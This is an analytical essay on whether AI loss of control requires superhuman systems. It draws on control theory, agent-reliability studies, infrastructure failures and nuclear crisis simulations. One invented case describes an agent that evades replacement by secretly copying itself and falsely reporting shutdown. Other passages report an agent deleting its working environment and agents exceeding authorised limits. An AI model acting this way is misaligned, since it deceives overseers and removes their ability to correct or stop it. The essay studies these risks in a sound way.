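Correcting a machine takes time, because people have to notice what it is doing, understand that it is wrong and then act. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a machine's speed alone could make correction come too late. The article's subtitle refers to learning machines that develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". People might be able to work out what such a machine had done, but only after it had finished.

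The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* reproduces one of Wiener's examples, the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. The boy makes a broom carry water for him while his master is away, and he is about to drown when the master returns. The broom is no cleverer than the boy, but it keeps doing what he told it, and he cannot stop it in time.

Wiener's argument does not need superhuman AI just because it involves fast machines. If speed alone made a machine superhuman, a mousetrap would be superhuman too. Whether a machine is too fast also depends on the people and equipment around it. Operators who need a minute to stop a system are too slow if it does its damage in ten seconds, but they have enough time if engineers build in a five-minute delay.

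Safety engineers have a method for analysing control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. STAMP is a theory of accidents developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, and STPA is a technique based on it for finding hazards. Engineers using STPA draw a loop in which a controller gives commands, an actuator carries them out, the controlled process responds, and a sensor reports the result to the controller. In the loop that Barrett and colleagues study, the controller is a person and the AI is part of the controlled process.

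On this account, people lose control when the loop fails to keep the system within its safety constraints, the limits it must observe to avoid unacceptable harm. This can happen even if every component works as its designers intended. The controller can contribute to an accident by not giving a command the system needs, giving one it doesn't need, giving one at the wrong time, or keeping one up for the wrong length of time. So a shutdown order that comes ten seconds late is as much a failure of control as one the AI ignores.

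The controller also needs an accurate idea of how the system behaves. Barrett and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes about its abilities. If people underestimate an AI system, they may rely on safeguards designed for a weaker one. If they overestimate it, they may give it work it can't do and lose control when it gets the work wrong.

A less intelligent controller can sometimes control a much more intelligent system. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers have applied STPA to such arrangements. A chief executive, for instance, controls an organisation whose thousands of members together know far more than she does. The comparison has limits, because AI may differ from an organisation in speed, in how relentlessly it pursues an objective, and in how widely it could deceive people.

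Recent incidents give the approach some support. Bouke examined 22 reports of agents that exceeded or tried to exceed their authorised limits. In 20 of them, the surrounding environment let an unauthorised action take effect, so what the agent tried to do was only part of the explanation.

Barrett and colleagues have not shown that their framework works for every kind of AI, because they analysed a simple loop during normal operation and left out groups of interacting agents, systems that improve themselves and arrangements with no single controller. They applied the framework to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and they leave open whether it could apply to AGI or superintelligence. Their idea of control is also so general that an exploding boiler counts as a loss of control. The framework explains how the correction premise can be true,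 but it is little help in judging whether the resulting harm would be catastrophic.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how much depends on the definition.

In the first case, a power company lets a specialised AI system open and close the switches on its network. One winter evening, an unusual combination of sensor faults leads the system to disconnect healthy lines, and the remaining lines overload. The failure takes four seconds, but the operators need twenty to understand the first alarm. They switch the AI off immediately, but some towns have no electricity for nine days.

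Hawley and Blumenthal's list covers this case because the system acted contrary to its operators' instructions. RAND's definition excludes it because the AI is specialised, and Bengio and colleagues would class it as a reliability failure. Stix and colleagues use a single estimate of economic damage to plot both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so their graph could not show that the AI was easy to stop but the blackout was not.

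In the second case, a general-purpose agent manages servers for a software company. When engineers schedule it for replacement, it starts a copy of itself on a forgotten server and reports that it has shut down. Three weeks later an accountant questions the server bill, and the engineers delete the copy in an afternoon.

This case sounds more like the popular idea of AI escaping control, and subverting shutdown is on the senators' list. But it does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because regaining control took little effort. The agent only had to deceive people who weren't looking. The case would meet the definition if the agent could stay hidden or keep running while skilled people tried to remove it, and then its abilities relative to theirs would matter.

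In the third case, a state pensions agency has used AI to calculate payments for fifteen years, and the staff who could do the work have retired. Parliament changes the rules, but the agency can neither adapt the system in time nor pay two million pensioners without it, so it keeps paying them under the old rules.

The AI is still doing exactly what the agency told it to do, so the case is hard to fit to Hawley and Blumenthal's list. Chin and colleagues would count it, because they define control in terms of setting and achieving goals, and the agency can no longer achieve the goal that parliament has set. They add that this kind of loss has long been possible. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which people know they should take a system offline but won't because they depend on it.

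| Definition | Grid controller | Agent that evades shutdown | Pensions agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI | No | No, people contained it | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| RAND | No, the AI is specialised | Only if it could have caused a catastrophe | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | No, the AI is specialised | Yes, read literally | Arguable, if the AI is general-purpose |
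| Bengio and colleagues | No, a reliability failure | No, recovery was cheap | No, a passive case |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In each case, people failed to correct the system in time, but for different reasons. The grid operators had too little time, the software engineers had false information, and the pensions agency had nothing to replace the AI with. The grid controller was faster than its operators, but none of the three systems otherwise had to be better than the people in charge of it.

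None of these events is a catastrophe, however, and they differ in whether a much worse version would require a more capable AI. The blackout could become far more deadly if the same fault struck many grids at once, even if the AI were no more capable. The hidden agent would probably have to do great harm before anyone noticed it, or survive a determined search, and either would take more ability than it showed.

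## Unreliable AI in critical infrastructure

Vallor accepts a version of the loss-of-control argument in which an AI system malfunctions in an important position. Such a system has no goal of its own, so it does not hide its mistakes or resist repair. Whether it could cause a catastrophe depends on what operators let it do, how often it goes wrong, how quickly people can respond and how far the damage spreads in the meantime.

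### What operators let AI do

Much of the AI in infrastructure only gives advice. Britain's National Energy System Operator has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on machine-learning forecasts of solar power for its control room. Southern Water, a utility in southern England, uses AI to interpret readings from sensors in its sewers and warn staff of blockages. A bad forecast or a missed warning can do harm only through what the staff then do or fail to do.

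Other systems act directly. Google announced in 2018 that AI was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and chose new settings. A conventional control system checked the settings against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time. Waymo's robotaxis drive on public roads without a human driver, although they can ask remote staff for guidance.

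Finance is somewhere in between. In their 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75 per cent of responding firms already used AI. Of the uses that firms reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of the agents now on sale.

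None of these systems had to be broadly superhuman to be deployed. Google's had to save more energy than the existing controls did, and a forecast only has to be better or cheaper than the one it replaces. The placement premise therefore doesn't depend on superhuman AI, though greater capability gives operators more reason to hand over work.

It is less clear whether AI already holds positions where a malfunction could kill many people. Operators have been most cautious about using AI in such positions, and some governments want them to stay cautious. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners advised that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for equipment that controls physical processes. Anyone who argues that catastrophe will come from placing AI in such positions is therefore partly predicting that this caution will weaken.

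### How often agents fail, and how

Most tests of AI agents report an average success rate. A power company would also need to know whether the failures come at random, and how bad they are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this separately from success. They took four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering:

- **Consistency:** the agent behaves in the same way each time it does the same task.
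- **Robustness:** it still works when conditions or instructions change slightly.
- **Predictability:** its confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- **Safety:** its failures do limited harm.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other set, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where AI agents issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2.

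Their measure of consistency for a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because an operator knows what to expect from either. An agent that succeeds three times in five scores only 0.04.

Consistency was low for every model, and agents often failed tasks they had solved before. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose considerably more. The agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA some of the newest had become worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures. An operator would need the model to make that distinction in order to choose which decisions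 a person should check.

The results on safety were better. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. However, another language model judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this raises its own reliability problems. They also used only one agent design for each set of tasks, and neither set involves running physical equipment.

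METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures their reliability by time horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. The gap between the two can be large, and which model looks better can depend on the success rate required. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older OpenAI model, had a shorter 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a longer 80 per cent horizon of 32 minutes.

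Even an 80 per cent success rate is far too low for infrastructure. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. The odds are 1 to 1 at a 50 per cent success rate, 4 to 1 at 80 per cent and 99 to 1 at 99 per cent. For Opus 4.5, raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent shortens the task by a factor of about 10.7. Raising it from 50 to 99 per cent shortens the task by a factor of 10.7 raised to the power of ln 99 / ln 4, or roughly 2,600, which leaves a task of about seven seconds. This is only an illustration, because a few faulty test tasks could distort the curve at such high success rates, but it shows that a long 50 per cent horizon is weak evidence of dependable work.

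These estimates are also dated. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. Newer models have since reached much longer horizons, and by May METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. The tasks all involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats this as an important limitation, because AI ability differs greatly between types of task. A water company can't use a horizon measured in hours of programming to determine how long an agent could safely run a treatment works.

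### Whether better AI would be reliable AI

If unreliability disappeared as AI improved, this version of the argument would apply only to a passing stage of the technology, and might apply least to superhuman AI. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable. They accept it for a model that never makes a mistake, since such a model is perfectly consistent. But two imperfect models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. One may always fail on the same tasks, which its operator can learn not to give it, while the other may fail on different tasks each day.

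Their data give some support to both sides. Models that reason step by step before answering were generally more reliable, and larger models tended to be better calibrated, more robust and safer. But smaller models were often at least as consistent, possibly because larger ones can find more ways to approach a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR's researchers introduced time horizons, gives a more optimistic account. It attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The two findings are compatible because an agent can recover from more of its own errors and still vary considerably between attempts.

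Another study asks what kind of mistakes remain as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency to repeat the same mistake, and variance is a tendency to give different results each time. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". To estimate it, they usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety.

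As models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Harder questions need longer reasoning, which could explain this pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the *same* question. The long attempts were again less consistent, although about equally accurate. Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

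Critics objected to that inference. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, points out that a model whose tiny error is almost entirely variance would count as extremely incoherent by this measure, even though it would hardly ever fail. It also argues that on most tests, larger models' errors became more consistent or stayed about the same. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism, including that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether future AI will have goals. It is better evidence that long tasks produce erratic failures in the models it tested, which matters here because agents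 in infrastructure would have long tasks.

Averaging several answers can reduce erratic errors. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. A system that only gives advice can easily use this method. But the researchers note that it is impractical for a series of actions in the world, because the world usually can't be reset between attempts. For example, an agent that opens the wrong valve may be unable to undo the effects before trying again.

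The number of failures depends on how many actions an AI takes as well as on its error rate. At 99.9 per cent reliability, an AI that takes 10,000 actions a day fails ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If one failure in a thousand is serious, that makes three or four serious failures a year. Making the system ten times as reliable would cut this to one every two or three years, but if the operator then gives it ten times as much work, the rate returns to three or four a year. By comparison, US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

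So the deviation premise is well supported for current agents, and it requires no superhuman ability. Future systems may become reliable enough to weaken it, but only if engineers improve reliability faster than operators extend the systems' responsibilities. A higher average score on a capability test would not show that this had happened.

### Why a small fault can outrun its operators

Ten failures a day are harmless if people catch them, but even skilled operators may not, as the sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and it rests on two properties of systems. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last,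 with little slack to pause or improvise. When a system has both properties, operators need to work out what is happening before they act but have no time to do so. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Extra safety devices, such as AI that monitors other equipment, don't necessarily help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly linear, meaning operators could usually follow how one event led to another. If a grid company added a controller whose decisions its staff could not follow, the grid would move towards Perrow's most dangerous category.

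Other researchers were more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. These included air traffic control and the electricity business of the Californian utility PG&E. Their staff train constantly, check one another's work and report mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

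This work shows that complexity and tight coupling do not make serious accidents inevitable within any given period. But Perrow never said how often they should occur, so a long safe record doesn't refute him. For AI, it matters more whether the conditions for high reliability would hold. The organisations in these studies knew their machinery in detail from years of running it. A utility that rents an AI model may know little about how it works, and the supplier can replace it overnight. Double-checking also works only if the second check does not fail for the same reason as the first.

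People who check a machine's work are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. The experimenters varied the quality of the first few suggestions, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether good work earned extra money. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it.

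Labelling data is much less serious than running a grid, and trained grid operators may well be more careful. But they would also see far fewer errors. Someone reviewing 10,000 AI actions in an eight-hour shift has less than three seconds for each, and if the AI is 99.9 per cent reliable, only about ten are wrong. Approval is almost always the right decision, so the reviewer gets very little practice at rejecting actions.

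The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows that automated systems can act faster than people can respond. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by US regulators, describes how an investment company used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and began quickly reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. US share prices fell steeply within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

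The selling program had almost no intelligence. It followed its settings, but the result was not what its owners wanted in a falling market. No trader could have understood the problem and stepped in within those 14 seconds. But an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier values within about half an hour, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The crash was not purely an accident, since prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel.

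So the Flash Crash supports the correction premise only in part. It shows that software can act too fast for people to correct, but also that engineers can build a correction that is just as fast. They could do this because exchanges can easily pause trading and can reverse trades. But a grid operator cannot stop electricity for five seconds without causing the blackout it wants to avoid.

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that a service run by Amazon's cloud division had gone down for 13 hours the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon disputed this account. It blamed an employee whose access permissions were broader than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said the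 outage affected only a cost-tracking service in one region.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The agent made a drastic choice, and its permissions allowed that choice to take effect. Limiting those permissions would have prevented the outage without making the agent more reliable. This is a reason not to assume, in the loss-of-control argument, that a malfunction will always escape correction. The outage also shows that a company expert in running computer systems can fail to set those limits.

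### Faults that many operators share

So far, each failure has affected one company or market. Infrastructure as a whole survives such failures because other providers can usually take over. A patient can go to another hospital, and a grid can import power from its neighbours. This protection depends on failures being largely independent.

Suppose that five operators each have a probability of 0.01 of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, the probability that all five fail on the same day is

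0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or about once in 27 million years. Now suppose that they all use the same AI model, and that a tenth of each operator's failures come from faults in it that hit every user at once. The probability of such a shared fault is 0.001 a day. The operators can still all fail separately on the same day, but this adds almost nothing, so the total is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009⁵ ≈ 0.001.

All five would then fail together about once every three years. The shared model would make this ten million times more likely, but each operator would be as reliable as before and so would see no difference in its own record.

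The figure of a tenth is invented, and the real one could be much lower, because operators using the same model will fail at the same moment only if something triggers the fault everywhere, such as an update from the supplier or an unusual event that affects them all. Five copies of a model facing the same emergency will all make the same mistake if the model's errors are mostly bias, but if the errors are mostly variance, the copies will tend to make different mistakes, or only some of them will make one. *The Hot Mess of AI* is therefore mildly reassuring about common-cause failure, provided its results extend to this kind of work.

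Operators could also buy from different suppliers. If three of the five used one model and two used another, and the models' faults were independent, the probability of all five failing on the same day would fall to about one in a million. But Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. If so, buying from several suppliers would give less protection as AI improved. Concentration is already visible in British finance, where the Bank of England's 2024 survey found that the top three model suppliers made up 44 per cent of the suppliers that firms named.

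A minor example occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights over much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Each car was cautious, as its designers intended, but the design relied on human help that was sufficient for a few cars and not for a whole fleet with the same problem.

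Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-cause failure, which they call common-mode failure, from propagation, in which one service brings down another that depends on it. The San Francisco incident involved both, since the power cut spread to the traffic lights and the cars then shared a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that simultaneous failures alone are not evidence of a cascade. The difference matters for repair because engineers can stop a cascade by separating the services, but a common fault remains in every system until someone fixes it.

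### From accident to catastrophe

Large infrastructure failures that did not involve AI give some idea of how severe a malfunction can be. In August 2003 a fault silently disabled an Ohio electricity company's alarm software, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that their lines were failing. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, according to the two countries' task force in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

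In February 2021, cold weather disabled many Texan power stations at once, an example of a common-cause failure. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm and its consequences. The grid operator said the grid had been 4 minutes 37 seconds from a complete collapse, from which recovery could have taken weeks or months.

These disasters were not catastrophes of the kind the severity premise requires. To become one, a failure would have to cover a much larger area, last much longer or coincide with another emergency. An AI model used in many grids could in principle cause such a failure if it malfunctioned, but nobody has shown that any current model controls enough equipment to do so.

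A natural objection is that people can always recover from an accident, because a malfunctioning system doesn't resist repair. A misaligned system might copy itself or mislead the engineers, but engineers can study a broken one, switch it off and go back to older equipment. On this view, malfunctions may cause weeks of severe harm, but they don't cause a lasting loss of control.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 both supports and complicates this objection. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Within a week, the company said about 97 per cent were working again. The repair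 succeeded, and nothing resisted it, but it took days longer than finding the fault because a single update had left millions of computers to be fixed separately.

The objection also assumes that the means of repair survive. Engineers who restart a grid need telephones, fuel and transport, and these need electricity. Most backup supplies last for hours or days. If a failure outlasts them, the water supply and communications begin to fail, and each failure makes the others harder to repair. If an operator used the same AI model to run its network and to diagnose faults, a failure of the model would disable its main repair tool along with the network. Staff who had stopped practising manual operation would be slower to take over. Sienicki and Sienicki note that disruptions manageable separately can do more damage when they coincide and weaken the response, and that shutting a system down late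 may prevent further harm without reversing what has already spread.

Unreliable AI would therefore cause a catastrophe only if it controlled essential services over a wide area, its faults struck many of them at once, and the failure continued after the means of repair ran out. The AI would not need to outperform people at anything except speed, and in a common-cause failure it might not need even that. The argument is sound in outline, and Vallor is right that it works without the word "superhuman". Its weakest point is the scale of the harm, because the evidence for unreliability and shared faults is much better than the evidence that together they could kill very large numbers of people.

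The step from catastrophe to existential catastrophe is harder still. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of an existential outcome that follows a catastrophe as

*p*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*),

where *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent outcome once the catastrophe has happened. If a catastrophe had a probability of 0.01 and *Q* were 0.99, the result would be 0.0001. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why evidence of danger to infrastructure is not enough. Someone could prove that a catastrophe was likely and still have shown nothing about *Q*.

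There are reasons to expect *Q* to be high for accidents. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are widely dispersed, and that some depend much less than others on infrastructure. Recovery need not restore everything people had before, and even a collapse lasting generations would not prove recovery impossible.

Sienicki and Sienicki reject the claim that systemic risks require superintelligence, because wide deployment and shared dependencies can be enough. But they concede that this "does not demonstrate that current or moderately capable systems can produce an existential outcome". Demonstrating that would take a credible path to a permanent loss.

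A malfunction alone offers no such path to extinction. A broken controller does not seek out survivors or sabotage their attempts to rebuild, so people in places it did not reach could begin again. An argument that extinction would follow needs a further cause, such as a nuclear war, to kill the survivors, and most of the argument would then be about that cause.

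## Unreliable AI in defence

Severity, the hardest premise to support for infrastructure, is easier to support in defence because governments already have weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. There would still be survivors, so the estimate does not establish an existential catastrophe, but it far exceeds the likely toll of any power failure.

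An AI system could contribute to such a war without controlling these weapons, by giving the people who control them a false warning, identifying the wrong target or rushing their decision. None of this requires the AI to outperform people, except perhaps in speed, so defence is the strongest case for Vallor's claim. However, most military AI has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and a mistake with a conventional weapon becomes a catastrophe only if it leads to a much larger war.

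### How a machine's error could start a war

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors.

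The placement and deviation premises were both true that night, and correcting the error depended largely on Petrov. It is less clear how close the world came to war. Even if he had passed the warning on, his superiors would have had to believe it and Soviet leaders to order a launch. The case also supports a broader conclusion than Vallor needs, because the satellite system was not AI in any modern sense. An argument about AI has to show that AI would make such errors more likely or harder to catch.

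AI might make false alarms rarer by learning to tell sunlight from missiles, but most alarms would still be false because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the probability of an attack is 0.1 per cent a year, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm once every ten years. There would be 100 false alarms for every real one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would still be ten for every real one. Officers who had hardly ever seen the system fail might also be quicker to believe a false alarm.

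Misidentification has already killed people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery classified a British Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen aboard. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned in training to trust its software. It also explained that even very rare errors mattered because allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft.

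A shortage of time makes both kinds of error harder to correct. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast. Detecting the launch and reaching the leader take up much of that time, so the leader may have only minutes to decide. AI could give the leader longer to think by interpreting the sensor data sooner, but an adversary that also acts faster could use up the time saved.

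Two sides' automated systems may also react to each other. Between the two Patriot shootdowns, equipment in an American F-16 warned the pilot that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery on his own side. Nobody was hurt, but the pilot had acted on one machine's reaction to another. Enemies' automated systems could set each other off repeatedly, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash, and the two governments would have no exchange to pause them. Governments may even have a reason to make intervention harder. A survey experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggests that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people then have less chance to hold back.

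### Language models in crisis games

Large language models bring these dangers into analysis and planning. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the US military was using Claude, a model made by his company, Anthropic, for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning. Researchers have had such models play games to try to find out what they would recommend in a crisis.

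*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which language models ran invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The models tested are now several generations old.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. Their options ranged from complete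 surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. When one player took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

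GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. This difference supports the deviation premise better than the overall rate does, because it shows that a model's past behaviour can be a poor guide to what it will do when circumstances change.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming up to three steps more severe, and only the player responsible knew that it was an accident. The simulation included the kind of malfunction Vallor worries about, and the malfunction did the most damage when the player had already escalated nearly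 as far as possible.

The games are weak evidence of how a model would advise a real government. Payne's scoring generally gave territory to whichever side acted more forcefully, and a large enough gain won the game, so escalating was often a good strategy. The briefings also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same briefings, which is true, but the set-up could still have made all of them more aggressive. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

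Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and varied which country the model was advising and how the situation was framed. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 prompts five times by choosing from a short list of options. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

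Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne counted games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Suppose that each of two players has an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn. The chance that at least one of them does so during a 16-turn game is

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48.

A tendency that looks negligible in a single answer would then lead to nuclear use in nearly half of games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from Payne's opponents, deadlines and scoring, and from the choice of models.

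Jensen and colleagues' more troubling finding is that the models were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The test itself caused some of this variation, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary. But a commander has little use for an adviser whose recommendation depends on the order of the options. Consistency alone is not enough either, because Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

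Neither study compared the models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, using a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. A poor strategist whose advice leaders trust would be at least as dangerous as a good one, so nobody in this debate has to show that models are better strategists than experts.

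### What standard military AI should meet

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that military AI should meet the same kind of safety thresholds as other dangerous technology. Such a threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act to reduce it. Khlaaf and West base their case on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk during the Cold War. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of life.

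Their argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can judge whether a system is safe enough without a threshold that society has accepted.
2. In a democracy, experts measure the risks, but elected representatives and regulators decide which risks to accept.
3. AI companies are now making that decision themselves and using the fear of falling behind China to justify a lower standard.

They conclude that armed forces should not rely on language models until the models meet established thresholds. They point out that American nuclear engineers developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition is no excuse for abandoning them.

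Khlaaf and West also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so safety assessments should treat it like other machines, even when it does a person's job. In the Patriot, for example, a fault in the classification software is present in every battery that runs it, unlike a tired operator's misreading of one radar screen.

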